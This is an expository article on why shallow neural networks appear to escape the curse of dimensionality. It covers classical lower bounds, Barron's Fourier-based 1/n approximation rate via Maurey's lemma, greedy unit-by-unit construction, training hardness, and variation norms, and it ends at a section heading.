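# Why neural networks seem to escape the curse of dimensionality: variation norms and Barron-type bounds

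## What the curse of dimensionality is and what escaping it would mean

A method suffers from the curse of dimensionality when the number of parameters or examples it needs to approximate a function to a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Richard Bellman coined the phrase to describe how each added dimension multiplies the volume that a method has to cover. For example, a hundred evenly spaced points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.01, but covering a five-dimensional unit cube at the same spacing takes 10^10 points (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, *Mathematics of Data Science*, 2026).

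Neural networks seem to escape the curse of dimensionality. They work on images, sound and text with thousands of input variables or more, and their parameter counts, though large, are far from exponential in the number of inputs. One family of explanations goes back to 1993, when the statistician Andrew Barron proved that for a certain class of functions, the squared error of a network with one hidden layer falls like 1/n as the number n of hidden units grows, whatever the number of inputs. Later work widened the class and measured each function by a variation norm, which is roughly the total weight of the hidden units needed to build it. How much of the puzzle these results solve depends on which quantity is counted, and researchers in this field count several different ones.

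### The network and its error

A shallow network is a network with one hidden layer. For an input x with d coordinates it computes

f_n(x) = c_0 + c_1 σ(a_1·x + b_1) + … + c_n σ(a_n·x + b_n).

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, a_k·x, adds a number b_k called the bias, and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation. The output layer adds up the units with weights c_k. Since a unit depends on x only through a_k·x, its output changes only along the direction of a_k and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to it. Mathematicians call this a ridge function.

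Each of the network's n units has d inner weights, one bias and one outer weight. With a constant added at the output, the network has (d+2)n + 1 parameters, or 102,001 for 1,000 units and 100 inputs. For fixed n, this count grows only linearly with d, so any curse of dimensionality would have to come from how large n must be to reach a given accuracy.

Early theory used sigmoidal activations, which approach 0 as t → −∞ and 1 as t → ∞. Most recent theory uses the ReLU, max(t,0), or one of its powers, ReLU^k = max(t,0)^k. Units with a higher k are smoother.

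To score a network, Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, used the mean squared error under a probability distribution on the inputs: draw x at random, square the difference f(x) − f_n(x), and take the average. The distribution can be uniform over some region, or it can put equal weight on each training input, in which case the score is the ordinary training error. A stricter score is the maximum error over the whole region. (Some authors report the mean squared error and others its square root, so a rate of 1/n in one paper and n^(-1/2) in another can be the same result.)

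A method's error on a single target doesn't tell us much about the method, because it may happen to approximate that target well. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, therefore judge methods on a model class, a set of functions that encodes what one knows about the target in advance. The worst-case error is the largest error over the class when each function is approximated as well as n parameters allow. The approximation rate is how fast this error falls as n grows.

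### Counting cells

Suppose all we know about a target function f on the cube [0,1]^d is that moving every coordinate by at most h changes f by at most h. This makes f a Lipschitz function with constant 1. We can approximate f to within 0.1 everywhere by cutting each axis into ten equal pieces, which divides the cube into 10^d cells, and storing one value of f for each cell. One value is enough because two points in the same cell differ by at most 0.1 in every coordinate. With two inputs this takes 100 numbers, and with ten inputs it takes ten billion. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the same method would take 10^784 numbers, far too many to store.

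The exponential count comes from the class of functions, however the samples are used. The grid method is a little wasteful, since storing the value at the centre of each cell allows cells of side 0.2 and lowers the count to 5^d. But no method that works from sampled values of f can reduce it further. With fewer than 5^d samples, some cell of side 0.2 contains none. Suppose one target is zero everywhere except for a pyramid of height 0.1 inside that cell, and another has the same pyramid upside down. Both are Lipschitz with constant 1, and both are zero at every sample. The method must therefore return the same answer for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them.

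### What smoothness buys

Smoother functions are easier to predict from nearby values, so fewer parameters should be enough to approximate them. In the standard definition, a function has Sobolev smoothness r if its partial derivatives up to order r all have a finite mean square. The model class contains the functions for which the total size of these derivatives is at most a fixed bound.

*Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) uses polynomials to show where the classical rate comes from. Polynomials of degree below m in each variable have m^d coefficients, and their best root-mean-square error on the Sobolev class is of order m^(-r). With N = m^d parameters, the error is therefore of order N^(-r/d). Finite elements, the piecewise polynomials that engineers use to solve differential equations, have the same rate.

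The exponent is a ratio, so smoothness helps and dimension hurts. Halving the error multiplies the number of parameters by 2^(d/r):

| Inputs d | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1,024 |

The dimension drops out of the rate in the table if r grows in proportion to d. If r = d/2, for example, the squared error falls like 1/N. Barron pointed this out and also explained why it is of little use. A polynomial of degree at most one in each variable already has 2^d coefficients, so in high dimension nobody can reach an N large enough for the 1/N rate to apply.

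Smoothness can fail to help any method, not only polynomials, until the number of measurements is exponential in the dimension. Novak and Woźniakowski (2009) proved this in *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable* for infinitely differentiable functions on [0,1]^d whose values and partial derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. An algorithm may use any linear measurements of the function (point values, averages, Fourier coefficients) and may choose each one based on the earlier results. It is judged by its maximum error. Always answering zero gives a worst-case error of 1, and no algorithm with fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements does better, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. For 100 inputs, improving on that error takes at least about 10^15 measurements.

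The proof uses the functions that are linear separately in each of the sums x_1 + x_2, x_3 + x_4 and so on. They form a linear space of dimension 2^⌊d/2⌋. Each sum ranges over an interval of length 2, and on an interval that long the slope of a linear function cannot exceed the function's maximum absolute value. A single variable ranges over an interval of length 1, which is too short for this bound, so the variables are paired. No derivative of a function in the space therefore exceeds the function's own maximum, and every function in the space with maximum 1 belongs to the class. With fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements, some such function f gives zero on all of them, and so does −f. The algorithm therefore returns the same output for both and errs by at least 1 on one of them.

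The result is striking because the rate for this class is formally infinite. For any fixed d, the error eventually falls faster than any power of 1/n, but n must be exponentially large in d before this happens. Novak and Woźniakowski also extended the curse from the maximum error to averaged errors, with the bounds on the derivatives averaged in the same way. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2012), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions*, proved that even to compute the integral, a single number, takes exponentially many function values for functions with r bounded derivatives.

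### Why universal approximation does not help

Popular accounts often attribute the power of neural networks to the universal approximation theorems of 1989. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proved that shallow networks with any continuous sigmoidal activation can approximate any continuous function on the cube to any accuracy. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved a similar result for squashing functions, which rise from 0 to 1 and may be discontinuous.

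Neither theorem bounds the number of units needed. Cybenko argued by contradiction, without building a network or counting its units, so his proof doesn't directly give a bound either. If networks could not get close to every continuous function on the cube, there would be a non-zero way of weighting the cube's points, with positive and negative weights, under which every possible hidden unit averages to zero. Sigmoids approach step functions as they get steeper, so the weighting would also have to give zero on every half-space. Its Fourier transform would then be zero, and so would the weighting itself, which contradicts the assumption that it is non-zero.

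Hornik and colleagues wrote that their results left open how many hidden units a given accuracy requires, and they listed the growth of that number with the input dimension as a matter for further research. They also concluded that failures in applications must come from poor learning, too few hidden units or a target that the inputs do not determine. The curse of dimensionality could fall entirely under the second cause, since the number of units needed might grow exponentially with the dimension. Cybenko was more pessimistic and suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms" because of the curse.

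Polynomials, splines and wavelets are also universal, as DeVore and colleagues stress, and they all suffer from the curse on the classical smoothness classes. Universality therefore can't be what sets networks apart.

### Four questions in one phrase

The claim that neural networks "escape the curse of dimensionality" can be about the exponent of the rate, the constant in front of it, the number of training examples needed or the amount of computation training takes. A good result for one of these does not rule out a very poor result for another.

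Most of the famous theorems concern the exponent in the convergence rate. The classical rate N^(-r/d) has the dimension d in its exponent, so the error falls more slowly with N when d is large, whereas the exponent in Barron's rate 1/n does not depend on d.

But an error bound is a constant times a rate, and the constant can depend on the dimension. If the squared error is at most C/n and C doubles with every added input, then the number of units needed to guarantee a given error doubles too. Barron warned in the original paper that the constant in his bound depends on the target and can itself be exponentially large in d. He also described a Fourier method for functions whose mixed derivatives are square-integrable. Its rate has no d in the exponent, but it uses about n(log n)^(d−1) parameters instead of n. With ten inputs and n = 1,000, the extra factor is around 36 million.

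To keep the dependence on d from being hidden, specialists in the complexity of numerical problems fix an accuracy ε and study how n(ε,d), the smallest number of measurements that achieves it, depends on both ε and d. Vybíral (2013), in *Weak and quasi-polynomial tractability of approximation of infinitely differentiable functions*, gives the definitions. A problem suffers from the curse if n(ε,d) is at least c(1+γ)^d for some positive c and γ, for all small enough ε and infinitely many d. It is polynomially tractable if n(ε,d) is at most Cε^(-p)d^q, with C, p and q independent of ε and d. Approximating the infinitely smooth functions of Novak and Woźniakowski is not polynomially tractable, even though the convergence rate is infinite.

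A network also needs enough training examples, because in practice the target function is unknown and the parameters have to be estimated from M examples. Adding units lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, since more parameters must be estimated from the same data. Barron analysed this trade-off for his class of functions in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*. With n units, the total squared error is at most of order C²/n + (nd/M) log M, where C is again the target's constant. Choosing n to balance the two terms gives a bound of order C((d/M) log M)^(1/2). The number of examples needed for a fixed error therefore grows only slightly faster than linearly in d, as long as C stays moderate. A large C increases both the number of units and the number of examples needed.

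Proving that a small network exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Training has to search over all the inner weights at once, with no guarantee that it won't stop at a bad solution. Barron showed that one can add the units one at a time and keep the 1/n rate, which makes the search considerably smaller. But he knew of no algorithm that provably finds such a network in time polynomial in the number of variables, and he wrote that he had avoided the curse in accuracy but "not in terms of computational complexity". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still treats what a network can represent, what training finds and what carries over to new data as separate problems, each with its own assumptions.

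### Where an escape has to come from

The lower bounds for Lipschitz and infinitely smooth functions hold for every method that works from samples or linear measurements. The parameters of a network with adjustable inner weights need not be linear measurements of the target, but Novak and Woźniakowski's bound largely covers this case too. It holds for any scheme that encodes the target in fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ numbers, provided the numbers vary continuously with the target. The scheme can then use those numbers in any way, however nonlinear. The argument is the same as before, except that the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology supplies a function f with the same code as −f.

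Without the continuity condition, the number of parameters is no longer a meaningful measure of complexity. DeVore and colleagues point out that one can pick finitely many functions that come within ε of everything in a model class and draw a single curve through them. A position on the curve is one number, so one parameter is enough to approximate the whole class. Mao and Xu describe a formula with three parameters, built from two cosines and a rounding operation, that approximates every continuous function on [0,1] as closely as one likes. These constructions should not count as escaping the curse, because they store the information about the target in the digits of the parameters, and a tiny error in those digits ruins the approximation. Deep ReLU networks can benefit from a milder form of this freedom. Mao and Xu cite constructions that reach a rate of N^(-2r/d) on Sobolev classes, which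 doubles the classical exponent but still has d in the denominator.

With such tricks ruled out, the only option left is to change the class of target functions. *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about Sobolev functions. In a bound that Mhaskar proved for this class, the number of neurons grows exponentially with d. That bound alone could reflect a weakness of networks, but the paper also cites a result by DeVore and others, and concludes from it that no method of approximation can overcome the curse on the Sobolev class. The exponential growth therefore comes from the choice of class rather than from the use of networks.

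Vybíral showed that changing the class of functions can greatly reduce the number of function values needed, even with a crude method and no neural network. Novak and Woźniakowski had considered infinitely differentiable functions on a unit cube and let each of the d first derivatives be as large as 1. Vybíral instead required the maximum sizes of these derivatives to add up to at most 1, with a similar cap on the suitably weighted sum at every higher order. A function in this class can depend strongly on a few variables or weakly on many, but not strongly on all of them. A Taylor polynomial about the centre of the cube is then enough to approximate it well. With 100 inputs, a polynomial of degree 3 brings the maximum error down to about 0.06 using 176,851 function values, whereas the looser cap required about 10^15 to get the error below 1.

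Mao and Xu also conclude that the dimension-free rates for neural networks in the literature come largely from restricting the targets to smaller classes, not from any superiority of the architecture. The rates are still meaningful if the functions people care about satisfy those restrictions. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* (2010) takes the optimistic view that high-dimensional functions from real problems very often have more structure than the worst case. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that no theorem about a class of functions can establish.

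## How averaging over randomly chosen units gives a rate without the dimension

Barron obtained the 1/n rate for targets with a bounded Fourier norm by reasoning similar to that behind opinion polls. A poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for a city of 300,000, because its error depends on how many people the pollster asks and how much their answers vary. Barron treated the target function as the average of an enormous population of hidden units, and the network as a random sample of n of them.

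### The lemma on averages

The dictionary is the set of all hidden units the network may choose from, each already multiplied by an outer weight. For a fixed probability distribution on the inputs, the squared norm ‖g‖² of a function g is the average of g(x)², and the inner product ⟨g,h⟩ is the average of g(x)h(x). The mean squared error of a network f_n that approximates f is then ‖f − f_n‖².

Suppose every dictionary element has norm at most b, and suppose the target is a weighted average of dictionary elements:

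f = p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2 + … + p_m g_m,

where the weights p_j are non-negative and add up to 1. The number m can be astronomically large. The lemma states that for every n, some n elements of the dictionary (repeats allowed) have a plain average f_n with

‖f − f_n‖² ≤ (b² − ‖f‖²)/n ≤ b²/n.

The proof takes five steps.

1. Draw n elements h_1, …, h_n independently, picking g_j with probability p_j each time, and let f_n be their average. The expected value of each draw is p_1 g_1 + … + p_m g_m, which is f. So f_n − f is the average of n random deviations h_i − f, each with expected value zero.
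2. Expand the squared norm of that average. It equals 1/n² times the sum of ⟨h_i − f, h_k − f⟩ over all n² pairs (i,k).
3. Take expected values. If i and k differ, the two draws are independent, so the expected inner product is the inner product of the two expected deviations, which is zero. Only the n pairs with i = k survive, and the expected squared error is E‖h − f‖²/n, where h is a single draw.
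4. Expand once more: E‖h − f‖² = E‖h‖² − 2⟨E h, f⟩ + ‖f‖² = E‖h‖² − ‖f‖². Since every element has norm at most b, this is at most b² − ‖f‖².
5. A random quantity cannot always exceed its own average. At least one choice of n elements therefore has a squared error no larger than the expected one.

In step 3, the errors of different units point in unrelated directions and cancel on average, however many inputs the functions have. Neither the number of inputs d nor the number of elements m therefore appears in the result. The argument doesn't involve covering the input space, which made the grid method need so many points. The difficulty of approximating the target f is instead contained entirely in b and in the assumption that f is an average of elements no larger than b.

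The lemma also covers limits of such averages, including integrals over a continuum of units, because finite averages can come arbitrarily close to them. Good samples are common, since by Markov's inequality at least half of all draws have a squared error of at most 2b²/n.

Bernard Maurey found the result but did not publish it. Pisier (1980) presented it in a seminar at the École Polytechnique, in *Remarques sur un résultat non publié de B. Maurey*, and Barron thanked R. Dudley for pointing out the attribution. Geometers know the same fact as the approximate Carathéodory theorem. By Carathéodory's original theorem, any weighted average of points in D-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most D + 1 of them. If some error is allowed, the number of points no longer has to grow with D, because any weighted average of points in the unit ball is within 1/√k of a plain average of k of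 them. *Theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, and Tverberg without dimension* (2018) lists several people's versions of this estimate, all of order 1/√k but with different constants.

No better rate is possible for dictionaries in general. If the target is the plain average of N mutually perpendicular functions of norm 1, any weighted average of n of them has a squared error of at least 1/n − 1/N, which is almost 1/n when N is large. Tinarrage (2026), in *Sharp approximate Carathéodory theorem and application to iterated Delaunay refinement*, found the best possible constant when the space has a known dimension D. The gain is tiny unless n is comparable to D. For functions on 10,000 training inputs, D is 10,000, and with 100 units the guaranteed squared error falls from 0.0100 to 0.0099. Hidden units leave some room for faster rates, however, because units with similar weights are nearly the same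 function.

The lemma depends on measuring error by a mean square. *Optimality of no-dimensional bounds in Banach spaces* (2026) treats other measures of error and proves that the best rate in Maurey's lemma is k^(−1+1/p), where p is the "type" of the space, a number between 1 and 2 that describes how well random errors cancel. Mean squared error has p = 2, which gives the familiar k^(−1/2). The maximum error has p = 1, so the exponent is zero and the lemma gives no rate. Bounds on the maximum error need further arguments, which Barron and J. Yukich supplied soon after the original theorem.

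### Writing the target as an average of waves

To use the lemma, Barron had to show that a target with a bounded Fourier norm really is an average of hidden units of limited size. The Fourier representation writes a function as a superposition of waves:

f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω.

Here the frequency ω is a vector with d coordinates. The wave varies along the direction of ω, the length |ω| measures how fast it oscillates, and the size of the complex number f̂(ω) is the amount of that wave in f. Each wave is constant in every direction perpendicular to ω, so it is a ridge function, like a hidden unit. This is why Fourier analysis suits shallow networks well.

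Barron's measure of the target, the spectral Barron norm, is

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

C_f adds up the amplitudes of the waves in f, each multiplied by its frequency. Differentiating a wave also multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, so C_f is the sum of the amplitudes of the waves in the gradient of f. No slope of f can therefore exceed C_f, although a function can have bounded slopes and an infinite C_f.

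The theorem holds for any target with finite C_f, any bounded sigmoidal activation, any probability distribution on the ball |x| ≤ r and any n. It states that some network with n hidden units has a mean squared error of at most

(2rC_f)²/n.

Since f is real, only the real parts of the waves matter. Write θ(ω) for the phase of f̂(ω), and subtract the value of f at the origin:

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |f̂(ω)| dω.

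This is a weighted sum of waves, but the weights |f̂(ω)| need not add up to 1. Barron multiplied and divided by |ω|/C_f to turn the sum into an average. The new weights are Λ(ω) = |ω| |f̂(ω)|/C_f. They integrate to 1 by the definition of C_f, so they form a probability density. The waves themselves become

g_ω(x) = (C_f/|ω|) [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)].

Every g_ω is at most rC_f in size, however slow or fast the wave, even though its definition divides by |ω|. A cosine changes by no more than its argument does, so the bracket is at most |ω·x|, which is at most r|ω| on the ball, and the factor |ω| cancels. We subtract f(0) because the slow waves would otherwise have no common bound.

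The function f − f(0) is now an average of waves of size at most rC_f, so Maurey's lemma gives a squared error of (rC_f)²/n for a network with sinusoidal activation. Lee Jones had obtained a similar rate for sinusoids under a condition on ∫ |f̂(ω)| dω. Barron then turned to sigmoids because they were commonly used, though he remarked that sinusoids should be at least as well suited to a class of functions defined by Fourier transforms.

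### Building waves from hidden units

Along the direction of a wave g_ω, the coordinate z = ω·x/|ω| runs from −r to r as x moves through the ball, and the wave's slope in z is at most C_f. We can cut the interval from 0 to r into short pieces and replace the wave there with a staircase that jumps at each cut. Each jump is a step unit, which is 0 before a threshold and 1 after it, multiplied by the height of the jump.

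The staircase's total outer weight is the sum of the heights of its jumps, counting upward and downward jumps alike. A curve whose slope is at most C_f in absolute value can rise and fall by at most rC_f in total over a distance r, so the jumps from 0 to r add up to at most rC_f. The stretch from 0 down to −r uses steps facing the other way and adds at most another rC_f. The total weight is therefore at most 2rC_f, however many steps are used as the pieces shrink. Each wave is thus a limit of averages of step units, each multiplied by a positive or negative factor of size at most 2rC_f.

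As a sigmoid's inner weights grow, it approaches a step function everywhere except at the threshold. Barron chose thresholds that have probability zero under the input distribution, so the mean squared difference between the sigmoid and the step goes to zero.

Now the pieces fit together. The target, minus its value at the origin, is an average of waves. Each wave is a limit of averages of steps, and each step is a limit of sigmoids. An average of averages is again an average, so f − f(0) is a limit of averages of sigmoidal units of size at most 2rC_f. Maurey's lemma with b = 2rC_f gives the theorem. The resulting network has the constant f(0) at its output, and its outer weights add up to at most 2rC_f in absolute value. (If the sigmoid overshoots the range from 0 to 1, Barron applied the lemma to the steps and swapped in steep sigmoids afterwards.)

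Arbitrarily large inner weights would be awkward in practice, and Barron also worked out how large they need to be. For the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a steepness of about √n ln n is enough to keep the 1/n rate. With 10,000 units, the steepness is roughly 900, which makes each sigmoid almost a step function.

In a note added in proof, Barron reduced the constant with a simple trick. A sigmoid with values between 0 and 1 has size up to 1. Subtract 1/2 from it, and its values lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so its size is at most 1/2. The subtraction changes only the constant at the network's output, so the networks one can build are exactly the same. But b is now rC_f instead of 2rC_f, and the bound becomes

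(rC_f)²/n,

a quarter of the original.

### A Gaussian bump with 100 inputs

The Fourier transform of the smooth bump f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2) is the density of a standard normal vector, so C_f is the average length of such a vector. The average length is at most the root-mean-square length, which is √d because each of the d coordinates contributes 1 to the mean square. With d = 100, C_f is about 9.97, just under the bound of 10.

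On the unit ball, the theorem therefore guarantees a squared error of at most 400/n. With 100 units this bound is 4, although the function never exceeds 1. The baseline for comparison is a network with no hidden units, which can only output a constant. The bump stays between e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 and 1 on the ball, so the constant 0.803 is off by at most 0.197, and its squared error is below 0.04 under any distribution. Barron's original bound improves on this only when n exceeds about 10,000. With the smaller constant, the bound is 100/n and the threshold is about 2,600 units.

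Even this comparison is too favorable to the bound, which has to hold for every distribution on the ball and so can be loose for a particular one. If the inputs are uniform over the ball in 100 dimensions, nearly all of them lie close to its surface, where the bump is almost constant. The best constant approximation then has a mean squared error of only about 0.000035, and the better bound falls below this only at around three million units.

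Despite these numbers, the bump is not hard to approximate with sinusoidal units. It is exactly the average of cos(ω·x) when ω is a standard normal vector, and at a point x the variance of cos(ω·x) is (1 − e^(−|x|²))²/2, which is at most 0.2 on the unit ball. The average of n random cosines therefore has an expected squared error of at most 0.2/n there in any number of dimensions, and six cosines already have a better guarantee than the best constant. Most of the constant in Barron's bound comes from building waves out of steps. A typical wave in this bump has frequency 10, so it goes through about three full periods from one side of the ball to the other, and the steps must reproduce every rise and fall, each of which adds to the constant.

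The 1/n rate is the same in all these cases, but a squared error of ε takes (rC_f)²/ε units, which can be arbitrarily many. For the bump on the unit ball, this number is at most d/ε. In 100 dimensions, that bound gives 100,000 units for a squared error of 0.001, or about ten million parameters, which is a lot for such a simple function but far from exponential in d. The smallest ball containing the cube [−1,1]^d has radius √d, so on the cube the bound rises to d²/ε. For some other functions, C_f grows exponentially with d.

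Conversely, a function can have infinitely many inputs and a small constant. Barron extended the theorem to inputs that are whole signals x(t), with t between 0 and 1, and gave as an example

f(x) = exp(−½ ∫∫ x(s) x(t) R(s,t) ds dt),

where R is the covariance of a random signal whose variance is 1 at every moment. This is another Gaussian bump, but the mean squared length of its frequencies is 1 instead of d. C_f is therefore at most 1, and the original theorem bounds the squared error by 4/n on the unit ball. The number of inputs has no effect of its own on the bound. It enters only through the frequencies in the target and the size of the region.

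### Choosing the units without knowing the target

Carrying out the random construction would require drawing a frequency with probability proportional to |ω| |f̂(ω)|, and then a threshold that is more likely to fall where the corresponding wave is steep. Both draws depend on the target's Fourier transform, and someone who knew it would have little need for a network because they could compute the target from it directly.

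One could draw the units from another distribution and correct for it by halving the outer weight of a unit that turns up twice as often as it should, for example. Welper (2026) analysed this form of importance sampling in *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks*. The error still falls like 1/n, but the constant becomes the mean square of the corrected units under the new distribution, which can be much larger than the optimal constant or even infinite. The constant is smallest when the outer weight times the norm of the unit is the same for all units, so that every draw contributes equally.

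With one input, for example, a shallow ReLU network on [0,1] is a piecewise linear function that bends at the thresholds of its units. Differentiating the mixture twice shows that the unit with threshold w needs coefficient f''(w). The best sampling density is therefore proportional to |f''(w)| times the norm of the unit, and it puts most of the bends where the target curves most.

Now let the target be |x − 1/2|^α with α between 1 and 1.5. Its second derivative blows up at 1/2, but slowly enough that its integral is finite, so sampling from the best density gives the 1/n rate. Under uniform sampling, the constant involves the integral of the squared second derivative, which is infinite, so the lemma gives no rate. Welper expects the choice of density to matter even more in high dimension, where a good distribution has to reveal whatever low-dimensional structure the target has. The need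 to fit the units to the target also explains Barron's companion result that no set of basis functions fixed in advance can match the 1/n rate on this class when d is at least 3.

### Adding one unit at a time

Jones (1992), in *A Simple Lemma on Greedy Approximation in Hilbert Space and Convergence Rates*, proved the same rate without random sampling. Jones was studying neural networks and projection pursuit regression, a statistical method that fits data with a sum of ridge functions. Jones and Barron noticed together that the lemma would apply to sigmoidal networks if someone could show that the target was a limit of averages of sigmoidal units, and Barron's Fourier argument showed this.

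The greedy method keeps the network built so far, shrinks it slightly and adds one new unit:

f_n = α f_(n−1) + (1 − α) g.

Step n adjusts only α and the new unit g. The inner weights of the earlier units stay fixed, and their outer weights all shrink by the same factor α.

To see why this works, write e_n for the squared error ‖f_n − f‖² and B for b² − ‖f‖². Pick α, and suppose for a moment that g is drawn at random from the mixture that represents f. The new error is α(f_(n−1) − f) + (1 − α)(g − f). When we square it and take the expected value, the cross term vanishes because the expected value of g is f, exactly as in Maurey's proof. What remains is at most

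α² e_(n−1) + (1 − α)² B.

The best unit in the dictionary does at least as well as a random one, so the greedy choice satisfies the same bound. Setting α = B/(B + e_(n−1)) makes the bound as small as possible, and a line of algebra turns it into

1/e_n ≥ 1/e_(n−1) + 1/B.

Each new unit therefore raises the reciprocal of the squared error by at least 1/B. The squared error after one unit satisfies e_1 ≤ B, so after n units e_n ≤ B/n. Zhao also presents this as a deterministic explanation of the rate in Maurey's lemma. The constant is the same too, because Barron refined Jones's original proof.

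The search at each step need not be exact. In Barron's version, choose a slack ρ > 0 and let c = (1 + ρ)B. If step n comes within

ρc/(n(n + ρ))

of the smallest squared error available at that step, the final error is still at most c/n. With ρ = 1, the guarantee is 2B/n. At step 100 the new unit may then miss the optimum by B/5,050, about one per cent of the guaranteed error at that point. The tolerance shrinks like 1/n², so later units need a more careful search than earlier ones.

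Several variants keep the 1/n rate. One variant chooses the unit with the largest inner product with the current error f − f_(n−1), then sets the outer weights by ordinary least squares, which gives a bound of (2b)²/n. The relaxed greedy algorithm of DeVore and Temlyakov fixes the new unit's share at 1/n in advance. *Convergence Analysis of Greedy Algorithms with Adaptive Relaxation in Hilbert Spaces* (Berná and García, 2026) studied other powers of 1/n and a version that finds the best share at every step. *Approximation and Learning by Greedy Algorithms* (Barron, Cohen and colleagues, 2008) improved the theory for a wider family of these methods and extended it to targets that are not averages of dictionary elements.

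### The search inside each step

In a network with 100 inputs and 1,000 units, a greedy step searches over the 100 inner weights and one bias of a single unit, along with its share in the network, instead of fitting all 102,001 parameters at once. Trying ten values for each inner weight and the bias would still take 10^101 trials, so an exhaustive search runs into the curse of dimensionality at every step.

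A cleverer search still faces a surface with many separate optima, as Barron noted. McDonald and Barron (2024) showed why in *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors*. The fit of a new unit to the current errors is a sum over the training examples, and each example contributes curvature equal to its remaining error times the curvature of the activation. Because the remaining errors are positive for some examples and negative for others, the surface can bend upwards in one place and downwards in another, and an algorithm that only climbs can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. This is why Barron claimed to have avoided the curse only in accuracy.

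Experiments can avoid the obstacle by shrinking the dictionary. In *Resolution-Consistent Greedy Neural Approximation on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026), a greedy method chose from 128 candidate units and cut the test error by more than three orders of magnitude as it added units. But the candidates included all 20 units used to build the target, and 108 distractors. The experiment confirms that greedy selection works well when the right units are among the candidates. The paper does not present it as evidence that the search over continuous weights is tractable.

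More than thirty years after Barron's theorem, McDonald and Barron (2024) wrote in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* that no known optimisation algorithm fits a shallow network with fewer units than training examples, and outer weights of order 1/n, in a number of iterations polynomial in the numbers of examples and inputs. They also cited a hardness result for step units: no polynomial-time algorithm can always bring the average squared training error below a constant times (nd)^(−3/2). For n = 1,000 units and d = 100 inputs, (nd)^(−3/2) is about 0.00000003, while the 1/n of Barron's theorem is 0.001. The hardness result therefore concerns far smaller errors than the theorem guarantees, and an efficient algorithm that reaches order 1/n on noise-free data remains possible.

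McDonald and Barron replace the search for the best weights with random sampling that favours weights that fit the data well. They introduced auxiliary random variables that split the many-peaked distribution over weights into log-concave distributions, which have a single peak and can be sampled efficiently with known algorithms. The proof requires the number of parameters, nd, to be at least a constant times (βM)², where M is the number of training examples and β sets how strongly the sampling favours a good fit. They could not combine this requirement with the conditions under which they could guarantee a small error on new inputs.

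## Which functions are cheap for a shallow network: the variation norm and its relatives

Maurey's lemma gives the 1/n rate for any target that is an average of hidden units of bounded size. Barron's Fourier condition guarantees this for sigmoidal units, but it excludes some functions that a network with three hidden units can compute exactly. A more direct approach is to measure a function by the total outer weight a shallow network needs to build it. Several groups arrived at this measure from different starting points and gave it different names.

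### Two definitions of the cost

Let the dictionary D now contain the hidden units without their outer weights, which we count separately. Take all combinations of units whose outer weights, positive or negative, have absolute values adding up to at most 1, and add the mean-square limits of such combinations. The result is the closed convex hull of the units and their negatives. It contains everything one can build with a total outer weight of 1. A larger function may enter this set once we divide it by a big enough number, and the variation norm is the smallest number that works:

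‖f‖_D = inf { c > 0 : f/c lies in the closed convex hull of D and −D }.

The definition goes back to work by Věra Kůrková and Marcello Sanguineti. If no c satisfies it, the norm is infinite. The functions with finite norm form the variation space. If every unit in D has norm at most K, Maurey's lemma bounds the squared error of the best network with n units by K²‖f‖_D²/n.

A dictionary of ReLU units must restrict both the inner weights and the bias. Doubling them doubles the unit's output, so the size of the outer weight is meaningful only once we fix the length of the inner weight vector, usually at 1. The bias needs a limit because ReLU(x + B), divided by B, approaches the constant 1 as B grows, so with unlimited biases constants would have variation norm zero. Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Characterization of the Variation Spaces Corresponding to Shallow Neural Networks*, therefore restrict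 the bias b to an interval just wide enough for the hyperplane where the unit switches on to reach every part of the domain.

A different definition starts from infinitely wide networks. Spread outer weight over all the units in the dictionary, in lumps or as a continuous density, with positive and negative parts. Mathematicians call such a distribution of weight a signed measure μ, and it builds the function

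f(x) = ∫ ReLU(w·x + b) dμ(w,b).

The variation norm of f is the least total mass, counting negative mass as positive, of any measure μ that represents f. We take the least because many measures can represent the same function. *Representation formulas and pointwise properties for Barron functions* (E and Wojtowytsch, 2020) gives the example of x_1² + x_2² on the unit disc, which can be built from units pointing along the two coordinate axes, along any other pair of perpendicular axes, or evenly in all directions.

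Siegel and Xu proved that the two definitions agree whenever the dictionary is compact, which covers ReLU^k for every k. One half of the proof splits a measure into small pieces and replaces each piece with a single unit, which gives a finite combination with no more total weight than the measure. The other half starts with a sequence of finite networks, each with total weight at most 1, that converges to f. Because the allowed inner weights and biases form a compact set, some subsequence of the weight distributions also converges, and its limit is a measure of mass at most 1 that represents f.

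The definitions can disagree for sigmoids with unbounded inner weights. A step function is a limit of increasingly steep sigmoids, so it lies in their closed convex hull and its norm under that definition is at most 1. But any mixture of smooth sigmoids with finite total mass is continuous, so no finite measure over them represents the step.

### One input: how much the slope changes

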